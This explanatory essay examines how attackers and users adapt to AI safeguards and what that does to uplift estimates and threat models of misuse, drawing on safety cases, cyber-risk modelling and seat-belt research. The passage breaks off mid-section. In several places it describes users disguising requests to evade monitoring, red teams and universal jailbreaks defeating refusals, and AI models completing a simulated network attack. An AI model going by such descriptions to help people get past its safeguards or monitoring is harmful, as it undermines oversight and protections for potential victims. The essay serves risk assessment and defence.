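# How people adapt to AI and its safeguards, and what this does to threat models of misuse

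## Threat models, uplift and the assumption that people stay the same

A threat model of AI misuse describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, how, with what resources and with what chance of success. AI developers write threat models, add safeguards, and estimate how much the safeguards lower the risk. Many of these estimates include the assumption that attackers, ordinary users and defenders will behave the same way after the safeguards are added as they did before.

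Drugs that prevent HIV show how the assumption can fail. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), taken by HIV-negative people, lowers the chance that a given contact with an infected partner passes on the virus. It has also changed whom some people will accept as a partner. *HIV seroconcordance among heterosexual couples in rural KwaZulu‐Natal, South Africa* cites research in which young men in the United States who have sex with men described becoming open to partners of a different HIV status as PrEP became available to them.

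Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drug cuts the risk per contact by 90%, and the share of a user's partners who have HIV doubles from 5% to 10%. The user's overall risk falls by 80%, because a tenth of the old risk now applies to twice as many risky contacts. The offset, which is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit lost because behaviour changes, is 10 points out of 90, or about 11%. With the same doubling, a drug that cut the risk per contact by 40% would raise the user's overall risk to 1.2 times its old level (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

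AI safeguards raise the same question. How do people respond when a developer makes misuse harder or a new model makes it easier, and how wrong is an estimate that ignores their response?

### The basic terms

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose, for instance to run a scam or break into a hospital's computers. A safeguard is any measure that makes this harder. The AI model may refuse a request, the developer may monitor conversations and ban accounts, or a company may check a customer's identity before granting access.

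The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how firms build threat models for cyberattacks in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Firms start from the worst outcomes, break an attack into steps, list the tools, skills and money each step takes, and look for steps where attackers now get stuck and an AI model could help them. The Forum also tells firms to state their assumptions and keep updating them, since attackers keep trying new techniques. The industry therefore knows that people adapt, but firms make these updates after a change has happened, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about it beforehand.

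Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in expected harm, that an AI system causes compared with what was available without it. Researchers typically measure it by giving some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how the two groups do on a task. The baseline is the level of risk without the AI system, and different bodies set it differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches a threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021 (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch). The *International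 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "marginal risk" as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some harmful project with the tools of 2021, 5% with AI models that anyone can already download, and 6% with a new model. Uplift is 4 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 1 point against the current one. Both figures are correct. The first measures how much AI has raised the risk since 2021. The second measures what the new model adds, but it rests on an assumption about behaviour, namely that the novice would otherwise have found and used a downloadable model.

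Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, outside the developer's monitoring. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), their developers cannot watch for patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use back to its source, and users can remove the safety features. The largest of these models still take expertise to run and modify, so according to the framework, well-resourced actors are likely to pose most of the risk from them. For everyone else, a smaller open-weight model may be good enough to serve as a substitute, which is any tool, route or accomplice that is adequate for the same purpose.

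Developers and governments rely on uplift estimates because they have to decide whether to allow a release before anyone has seen what the public does with the model. OpenAI does not deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it judges the risks sufficiently minimised, using threat models that take its safeguards into account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy requires the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. The law now relies on such assessments too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks under a California statute and systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice.

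### What a static model holds fixed

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three questions: whether a system can serve a harmful purpose at all, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. An uplift study helps answer the second question. The answer to the third depends on the model and on people's skills, resources and intentions, which Goldstein and Sastry stress are hard to find out.

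A static threat model settles that last question by assumption. The number, effort, methods and tools of the people in it do not respond to the capability or safeguard under assessment. Modellers usually hold some or all of five quantities fixed:

- How many people try. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a structured argument that a hypothetical developer could use to show that its safeguards keep risk low. They assume a fixed number of attempts a year, whether the AI assistant is absent, unprotected or protected.
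- How long they persist. Clymer and colleagues also use a single estimate of how much time novices will invest. Someone prepared to spend six weeks spends six weeks, however helpful or obstructive the assistant turns out to be.
- Which tool they use. The comparison is between one assistant and none, so a person whom the assistant refuses keeps working at its defences. Yet the research organisation FAR.AI, in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between companies, and warned that people stopped by one model could shop around for another.
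- Whom they work with. The novice in the safety case is a "lone wolf" with less than $30,000, and each attempt is independent of the others. Nobody recruits a partner because the work has become harder, or drops one because he has become a liability.
- What defenders do. Murray and colleagues model in detail how attackers might use AI, and leave out the new defences that their targets might put up in reply.

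Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but write that all can be made conservative, meaning that a developer can set them to overstate the risk. They also want the developer to keep testing its safeguards after release. Whether a conservative setting exists for every quantity depends on which way people's behaviour would change, and a modeller has to know that before choosing the setting.

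A threat model can hold some factors fixed and let others change. Murray and colleagues let four factors change as AI improves: the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Across nine kinds of cyberattack, they estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised total risk in seven. No single factor accounted for most of the rise, and each of the four contributed in at least one scenario, so a model with fixed numbers of attackers and attempts would have missed part of it. These estimates rest on judgement rather than measurement, and for eight of the nine scenarios they came from language models playing the part of experts. In the one scenario that human experts assessed, the experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability cannot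 exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. Still, the disagreement helps to explain why modellers are tempted to hold the behavioural numbers fixed, because those numbers are so hard to estimate.

Computer scientists who test defences use "static" in a narrower sense. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), calls a test static when the attacker does not adjust to the defence. The survey reports that most tests of defences for agents are static, and that in machine learning generally, researchers often break a defence soon after its release because the original tests had no adaptive attacker. An adaptive test lets the attacker change technique against a given system, but it does not measure whether more people attack, give up, or go to a different system.

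### Three ways in which people change

Risk compensation is taking more risk or less care because one feels better protected. Displacement is moving to another target, place, time, method or tool when the first choice becomes harder. Selective partnering is choosing whom or what to work with based on known risk, which changes the makeup of the remaining pool.

One safeguard can cause all three kinds of adaptation. For example, an email provider might install a filter that stops most fraudulent messages and passes the senders' details to the police. Office workers might then become less careful with the messages that still get through (risk compensation). A fraud gang might switch from email to telephoning its victims (displacement). It might also stop hiring strangers from online forums and work only with people it has known for years (selective partnering), which would leave the forums to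 newcomers and informers.

An estimate based on the filter's catch rate would leave out all of these effects, which may not all bias it in the same direction. Careless workers and a busy telephone line both reduce the filter's benefit. It is harder to tell whether the change of partners reduces or adds to it, because the gang is now more difficult to infiltrate, but the newcomers have lost access to skilled help and may do less damage than before.

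The idea of selective partnering, which epidemiologists call selective mixing, comes from the study of infectious disease, and applying it to AI misuse is an extension. *Behavior changes in SIS STD models with selective mixing* mathematically models sexually transmitted disease when people's desirability as partners depends on infection, and *The impact of partner selection in the transmission dynamics* (2025) continues that work. The best-known real case is serosorting. A systematic review for the World Health Organization, *Serosorting and HIV/STI Infection among HIV-Negative MSM and Transgender People*, defines it as limiting one's sexual partners to people of the same HIV status.

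None of that is evidence about criminals. A sexual partner may pass on a virus, whereas an accomplice brings the risk of arrest or of being cheated, and in AI misuse the "partner" may be a piece of software. But the idea that a pool of partners changes as people choose within it still applies. According to the review, people generally look for partners of the same status so that they can do without condoms, and this complication probably carries over too. Selective partnering and risk compensation then occur together, so estimating them separately and adding the results may count the same change twice.

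### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem long before anyone worried about chatbots. In 1976 Robert Lucas attacked the large statistical models with which governments forecast the effects of their policies. Such a model consists of relations estimated from past data, for instance between income and spending. Those relations, Lucas argued, reflect the decisions of people doing the best they can under the policy then in force. A new policy gives them reason to decide differently. The relations therefore shift, and the old estimates cannot show what the new policy will do. (Ragnar Frisch had made much the same argument in 1938, but Lucas's name stuck.)

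The textbook case is the Phillips curve. In past data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, but this relation held only while workers and firms expected prices to rise slowly. Governments seemed able to get more jobs by accepting more inflation, until workers and firms came to expect faster inflation and built it into wages and prices. The extra jobs then went away.

Much the same argument applies to safeguards. Suppose a developer's monitoring system flags 70% of the users who make harmful requests, while the only consequence is a refusal. The developer decides to ban everyone the system flags, and forecasts that this will remove 700 of every 1,000 users who make harmful requests. But the 70% rate was measured on people who had little reason to hide. When detection means losing their account, some will disguise their requests, and the rate might drop to 40%, so the developer would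 remove only 400. Flagged requests would still become rarer, which may look encouraging, but the developer couldn't tell from this alone whether people gave up, learned to hide or moved to another model.

The critique does not settle how much any of this matters in a given case, which is an empirical question. Keynesian economists looked for the shifts in behaviour that Lucas described, and many concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. Economists have usually responded to the critique by building models on things that policy should not alter, such as people's tastes and the available technology. For misuse, the counterparts would be what people want to achieve, what they can afford and how much risk of arrest they will accept. These should be more stable than the number of attempts, but they are harder to observe.

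A similar dispute arose in threat assessment in 2008, when the US National Research Council published *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a review of a government computer model covering 28 biological agents. The model represented terrorists' decisions with probabilities supplied by experts. The Council's committee thought this method suited natural disasters but was a fundamental mistake for terrorists, who watch a country's defences and adjust to them. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a given course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised against using the model for decisions, partly for this reason and partly because it found mathematical errors and needless complexity.

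Its proposed replacement also makes an assumption about behaviour. The committee wanted models of intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their aims as effectively as they can. That describes a well-organised group better than a novice working alone, who may not know what safeguards an AI model has until it refuses his request, and may then have no backup plan.

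## What a quantitative uplift model holds fixed

Clymer and colleagues published a safety case in May 2025 that includes a half-page uplift model and lists its assumptions. Their hypothetical developer worries that novices might use its AI assistant to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the assistant adds less risk than some threshold.

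Uplift in this model is the extra harm from everyone who might attempt misuse, whereas Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), for example, define it for a single user. To calculate this harm from one person's uplift, a modeller has to know how many people try, how long they keep going and which tools they use.

### How the model works

The model starts from a curve, p(t), which gives the chance that someone succeeds after investing an amount of time t. There is one curve for people with no assistant, one for people with an unprotected assistant and one for people with a protected assistant. Experts estimate the first curve from what they know of the threat, and the second with the help of tests of the assistant's capabilities. They also estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the expected damage from one success (D), and how the time that people invest varies from one attempt to another,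 f(t). The annual risk is then:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths, weighting each length by how common it is. Uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would make uplift negative for any assistant whose safeguards slow people down at all. The no-assistant curve, which the paper defines as an input, would also go unused. The calculations below use the no-assistant curve.

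The model treats safeguards as lost time. The developer pays a red team (people who act as attackers) to get the protected assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. Account bans also count as lost time. Suppose a novice can complete Q requests a day with an unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra days. The novice then needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success that would take r/Q days without safeguards.

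For instance, a novice who needs answers to 90 requests and makes three a day would finish in 30 days without safeguards. If the safeguards add 60 days, the same work takes 90 days. How much this lowers the risk depends on how long people keep trying. Someone who gives up after six weeks would now stop well before finishing, while someone prepared to spend a year would still finish, two months later.

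### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions:

1. Novices succeed only if they invest at least two weeks.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over it.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt requires.
5. Users make the same requests of a protected assistant as of an unprotected one, in the same order, and just spend longer getting answers.
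6. Users aim for a fixed number of answered requests per day and gain little from more.

The fixed number of attempts matters most, because it multiplies everything else. The model also fixes the time people are willing to invest, although this isn't listed separately.

Assuming that attempts are independent has little effect on expected damage. Twenty attempts with a 2% chance each produce 0.4 expected successes, whether or not they are independent. Independent attempts have a 33% chance of producing at least one success, while attempts that all depend on the same leaked trick have a 2% chance of producing twenty. The larger problem with assuming independence is that it rules out learning. A novice who fails and posts his notes online raises the next person's chance of success, and therefore the expected damage.

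Clymer and colleagues relax the assumption about requests when they describe the red team's work. The team may reword requests, split them up or make them in any order, and may use other AI models or buy jailbreaks on black markets. But the answers they submit must come from the assistant under test. They can therefore use another model to help break the safeguards but not to answer the requests, whereas a real novice could look for answers elsewhere. Suppose ten of the 90 requests account for 50 of the 60 lost days, and the novice can find those ten answers elsewhere in five days. The safeguards then delay him by 15 days instead of 60.

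The paper also simulates the release of a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model answer almost any request it should refuse. With the example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so Clymer and colleagues conclude that a developer who responds within one month is fast enough. They assume that the jailbreak does not change the rate or spacing of attempts, but news of it might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried. These people would still need at least two weeks, and probably months, so the developer would have some time, though less of the three months would remain if more people came.

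The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the safety case. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's summary of the work, says that more people will try to evade the safeguards during deployment and recommends continuous testing in response. This testing should show whether the safeguards have become easier to evade, but it would not show whether attempts at serious harm have doubled, because a red team measures how long evasion takes, not how many people are trying.

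### A hundred attempts

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the fixed quantities matter. Of 100 attempts a year, 80 last one month and 20 last six months. Trials with human volunteers can supply some of the success rates for a real model. Here they are as follows:

| | Success after one month | Success after six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
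| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.4 |

The protected assistant's uplift is 0.2 successes a year, or one extra success every five years. Without safeguards it would be 1.6, so the developer can report that the safeguards remove seven-eighths of the uplift.

**More people try.** Suppose the assistant makes the task look easier and attempts double, with the same mix of short and long ones. The protected assistant now goes with 0.8 successes a year. The risk without it is still 0.2, because the newcomers would not have tried, so uplift is 0.6, three times the reported figure. In general, if a₀ people try without the assistant and a₁ with it, and their average chances of success are p₀ and p₁:

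Uplift = a₀ × (p₁ − p₀) + (a₁ − a₀) × p₁

A model that fixes the number of attempts includes only the first term, which is 0.2 here. The second term, the harm done by newcomers, is 0.4, but its size depends on who they are. If all 100 gave up after a month, they would add no harm, because nobody succeeds with the protected assistant in that time.

**People use a rival model.** Suppose an unprotected open-weight model gives a 3% chance of success over six months and none over one month. All 20 persistent people use it instead of the protected assistant, so the expected number of successes is 0.6 a year whether or not the assistant exists. The assistant's uplift is zero, but total risk is higher than the 0.4 in the developer's report. Without safeguards, the persistent people would have used the assistant and the risk would have been 1.8. The safeguards therefore prevent 1.2 successes rather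 than 1.4, an offset of about 14%.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with models that were already available, including the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It gave more weight to the difference from existing technology than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that such a comparison does not settle how much harm a release could eventually cause, since users can go on modifying the model.

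Measuring each model only against its rivals also lets risk build up. Suppose five more open-weight models appear, each raising the persistent users' chance of success by one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully report an uplift of 0.2, yet total risk rises from 0.6 to 1.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this "slippery slope" and advises against judging open-weight releases only by comparison with earlier ones.

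**Some people find a partner.** Suppose five of the 20 persistent people team up with someone skilled, which gives them a 6% chance of success, while the other 15 stay at 2%. The total is again 0.6. The uplift depends on whether the five would have found partners without the assistant, which nobody can observe directly. If they would have, and would have done just as well, the risk without the assistant is 0.45 and the uplift is 0.15. If they found partners only because the assistant got them far enough to interest a skilled person, the risk without it is 0.2 and the uplift is 0.4.

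**Some people give up.** This can make total risk lower than the fixed model predicts, whereas in the cases above it is higher. Suppose 10 of the 20 persistent people take the assistant's refusals as a sign that someone is watching them, and stop after a month. Expected successes fall to 0.2, the same as with no assistant.

| What people do | Risk with the protected assistant | Risk without it | Uplift |
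|---|---|---|---|
| Behave as the model assumes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Make twice as many attempts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Use an open-weight rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Find partners because of the assistant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Find partners they would have found anyway | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Give up early | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The fixed model can overstate or understate both uplift and total risk, and it can overstate one while understating the other. When people use the open-weight rival, for example, the fixed model overstates uplift and understates total risk. A developer deciding whether to release the assistant cares mainly about its uplift, while a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines cares about total risk.

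### How far conservative settings help

Clymer and colleagues offer the defence that every assumption can be made conservative. This is easy for some quantities. A developer can hire a red team more skilled than the average novice, or set the number of useful requests per day at the top of the plausible range. Both choices make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

The number of attempts is trickier to set. A cautious developer who expects the assistant to double attempts from 100 to 200 might enter 200. But the model uses the same number with and without the assistant, so the baseline doubles too, and uplift comes out at 0.4 instead of the true 0.6. The developer would have to enter 300 to get the right answer. If the protected assistant were no more useful than having no assistant, the model would give an uplift of zero for any number of attempts, even if the assistant's reputation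 drew in another hundred people and doubled the risk.

Assuming greater persistence can lead a model to underestimate uplift, so it is not always conservative. Suppose the assistant helps people who have only six months for the project, but people who spend two years on it succeed 10% of the time with or without the assistant. A developer who assumed that everyone would spend two years would miss that help and find no uplift.

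One solution is to set the risk without the assistant to zero, which attributes all the harm its users do to the assistant. With 200 attempts this gives an uplift of 0.8, above the true 0.6. This avoids underestimating the uplift, provided that the developer can put an upper limit on how many people the assistant will attract. But it produces a large overestimate in other cases. The same settings would attribute 0.8 successes a year to the assistant when everyone dangerous was using the open-weight rival and the assistant's real contribution was zero. Clymer and colleagues recognise this danger. They describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though better than no model, and warn that evaluations which are too conservative may raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

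Changing the uplift model's parameters for the assistant cannot account for the harm that people do with a rival AI model. The safety case concerns only the risk that one assistant adds, so this omission is not a flaw in it. But it does mean that the uplift model's output is not a forecast of how much harm will occur.

### Estimating the number of attackers separately

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method that lets more of these quantities change. First, the modeller chooses a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Second, the modeller breaks each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The third step is to estimate these quantities for a world without AI. Fourth, the modeller picks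 indicators of what an AI system can do, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Fifth, experts estimate what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Sixth, a computer draws many values from the range of estimates and combines them into a distribution of total risk.

Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the attempts per attacker because AI may affect them differently. It can tempt new people to try, and it can also let existing attackers work faster. In the companion study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combine the two in a measure called volume uplift:

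Volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts each with AI) ÷ (attackers without AI × attempts each without AI)

In the example with 100 attempts, volume uplift would be 2 if attempts doubled. Clymer and colleagues fix it at 1.

The six-step method still leaves out part of the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Murray and colleagues say that they do not measure this link, although one would expect more people to try when success is more likely. They capture some of it because experts estimate both quantities for the same level of AI capability, but both can also depend on other things, such as how hard the attack is. Suppose a certain kind of attack is equally likely to be easy, with 150 attempts and a 0.6% chance of success per attempt, or hard, with 50 attempts and a 0.2% chance. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance gives 100 ×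 0.4% = 0.4 successes. The true average is 0.5, because more people try when the attack is easy.

The method also depends on experts being able to estimate behaviour, and there is little evidence that they can. To test their reviewing process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve estimates before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only probabilities of success. When Murray and colleagues compared the language models' estimates with the human experts' in the cyber study, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%.

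The six-step method can directly represent a rise in the number of attackers, but it is less helpful for the open-weight rival in the example. The cyber study's baseline is a world without AI, so it doesn't isolate what a developer's own product adds. Murray and colleagues also leave out safeguards, because determined attackers can currently get past most of them. They suggest later adding a multiplier for the chance that an attacker gains access. This would exclude all harm from attackers who fail to get in, even though some of them would go elsewhere.

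Partnerships between attackers are also hard to model, because each scenario describes one type of attacker. Murray and colleagues had this problem with criminals who break into computer systems and sell the access to others. Most of the damage happens after the sale, when a buyer uses the access for an attack. They estimated that damage only roughly, and suggest linking the seller's model to the buyer's in future work.

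*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds on the six-step method to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. In its model of cyberattacks, AI increases the number of attacks by a percentage that the modeller chooses. A single multiplier represents the conditions of release. It equals 1 for an AI model that the public can use through the developer's servers, is lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open weights. On the paper's central figures, restrictions would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep it below $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are illustrative. A more basic problem is that the multiplier for one AI model does not depend on which others exist. If a developer restricts its model and half the attackers move to a rival, the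 formula includes the fall in harm from the restricted model but not the harm they do with the rival.

### Whether attackers use the tool at all

In the basic example, everyone who could use the assistant did so. If only a share u of attackers use it, and the rest carry on as before, then:

Uplift = a × u × (p₁ − p₀)

If half of the 20 persistent people ignore the protected assistant, its uplift falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Assuming that everyone uses the assistant is usually conservative, but it can greatly exaggerate the risk.

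Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that tests of AI hacking ability leave out this share. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences would be. They write that a benchmark identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. They expect attackers to adopt it if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, takes little expertise to use, or helps them evade defences.

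Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. The FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models write fluent messages cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that scammers write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, researchers who test how convincing AI-written emails are may be measuring the wrong thing.

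The number of attacks is a weak guide to adoption, though. Phishers could have used AI to save work or to make each message more effective, without sending more messages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that adoption may be slow.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then asked three leading AI models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask during an attack, worded to hide any bad intent. The models answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate, because the models helped attackers learn known techniques faster but did not cut costs much, allow attacks on a far larger scale or enable complete novices to carry out a whole attack. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models were dangerous.

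That verdict applied to the models of the time. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AI models had to carry out on their own. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten tries, and Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in six of ten. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that tools that automated whole stages of an attack could save attackers a lot of work, and that the risk would rise considerably if such tools became freely available.

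Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. The objection is strongest when adoption depends on capability, because low use today may then be a poor guide to later use. Suppose half of the 20 persistent people use an assistant that raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%, for an uplift of 0.1. A better version raises it to 4%, which triples the improvement per user, so a forecaster who assumed constant adoption would predict an uplift of 0.3. If the better version also leads all 20 to use it, the uplift is 0.6.

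## Risk compensation, or taking more risk when protected

Attackers respond to safeguards, and the people the safeguards protect may respond too. James Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention researchers, described risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety by acting more riskily. For example, an AI developer with a good monitoring system may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

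Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent may park carelessly, although the insurance does nothing to prevent collisions. Risk compensation is taking more risk in response to a real drop in one's own danger, as when a driver speeds because her car has airbags. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, a paper on search engines that look for signs of disease in people's queries, treats the two terms as synonyms, but the remedies differ. An insurer can make the careless parker pay the first £200 of each claim, whereas the speeding driver already bears whatever risk remains to her.

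The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with his theory of risk homeostasis, which Hoyes and colleagues summarise in *Risk homeostasis theory*. Wilde held that people have a target level of risk, and that a population adjusts its behaviour until actual risk matches the target. The target depends on what people stand to gain and lose from caution and from risk-taking. If Wilde was right, better brakes cannot lower the accident rate for long unless something also lowers people's target. Risk compensation is a weaker claim, since the extra risk people take may offset a tenth of the added safety, all of it, or more.

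### Calculating the offset

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, distinguish two effects of wearing a belt. The direct effect is that an occupant is less likely to die in a given crash. The indirect effect is that drivers who feel safer may cause more crashes. For any safeguard:

Total effect = direct effect + effect through changed behaviour

Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm per exposure by 40%, where an exposure might be a mile driven or an email opened. If people respond with 20% more exposures, harm is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 of its old level, a fall of 28%. The direct effect is a fall of 40 points and the effect through behaviour is a rise of 12, so the offset is 12/40, or 30%. In general, if the safeguard cuts harm per exposure by a fraction d and exposure rises by a fraction x:

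Harm afterwards = (1 − d) × (1 + x) × harm before

Offset = x × (1 − d) ÷ d

People cancel the whole benefit when x reaches d ÷ (1 − d), which is 67% for this safeguard. The strength of the safeguard makes a big difference:

| Cut in harm per exposure | Change in harm if exposure rises 20% | Offset | Rise in exposure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +8% | 180% | 11% |
| 40% | −28% | 30% | 67% |
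| 90% | −88% | 2% | 900% |

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), expresses the relation with a feedback number, f:

Actual change = (1 + f) × change expected if behaviour stays the same

In the 40% example, f is −0.3. Risk homeostasis implies an f of −1, and an f below −1 means the safeguard does harm. An f above 0 means the safeguard works better than expected, perhaps because it makes people more careful. Evans preferred the term "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation" because a shortfall in safety does not by itself show why people behaved as they did.

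The calculation changes when the extra risk falls on people the safeguard does not protect. Cohen and Einav give round figures of 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people killed on US roads each year. Suppose, for illustration, that belts cut occupants' deaths per crash by 40% and crashes rise by 20%. Occupant deaths fall to 25,200, but deaths among pedestrians and others rise to 6,000. Total deaths fall by 22%, and the offset is 37% instead of 30%. This also suggests a test for risk compensation. Belts do not protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die.

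### Car safety rules and seat belts

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* describes a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman of the safety features that the US government had made compulsory in new cars, such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these features. Peltzman concluded from trends over time that the rules had not reduced deaths. They had saved some occupants, but more pedestrians had died and non-fatal accidents had increased. He attributed the gap between the engineering estimates and his own result partly to drivers taking more risks, and partly to the fact that some buyers would have wanted safety devices without any rule.

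Other economists soon got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used trends over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but far too little to outweigh the engineering benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

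National trends are weak evidence either way, because so much else about roads and cars changes over the same years. Cohen and Einav could compare American states, which passed seat belt laws at different times. They followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, using data on how many people wore belts. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To correct for this, Cohen and Einav used the changes in the law to isolate increases in belt use that did not come from dangerous conditions. They found that belts saved occupants' lives and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other road users. Earlier studies that had seemed to support Peltzman, including those by Garbacz, had not made this correction.

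Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. Careless driving by people wearing belts could explain the gap, but it may also arise because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law. They probably crash less often, so putting belts on them saves fewer lives than putting belts on average drivers would. Identity checks for AI could likewise prevent less misuse than expected, without anyone taking more risk, if the people who accept them are mostly those who were never going to do any harm.

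Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the result and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Most of the estimated effects on deaths outside the car were close to zero. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside the car rose in states that had switched from a weaker law to a stronger one, in three of four versions of the analysis. A small offset is therefore possible, but far from the complete one that Peltzman reported. Evans had put f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which allows for either a slight loss of benefit or more careful driving, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds drivers that they might crash.

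### When an offset is likely

People can respond only to protection they believe they have. Few drivers know whether their car has steel beams inside the doors, and Evans expected riskier driving to offset almost none of the beams' benefit.

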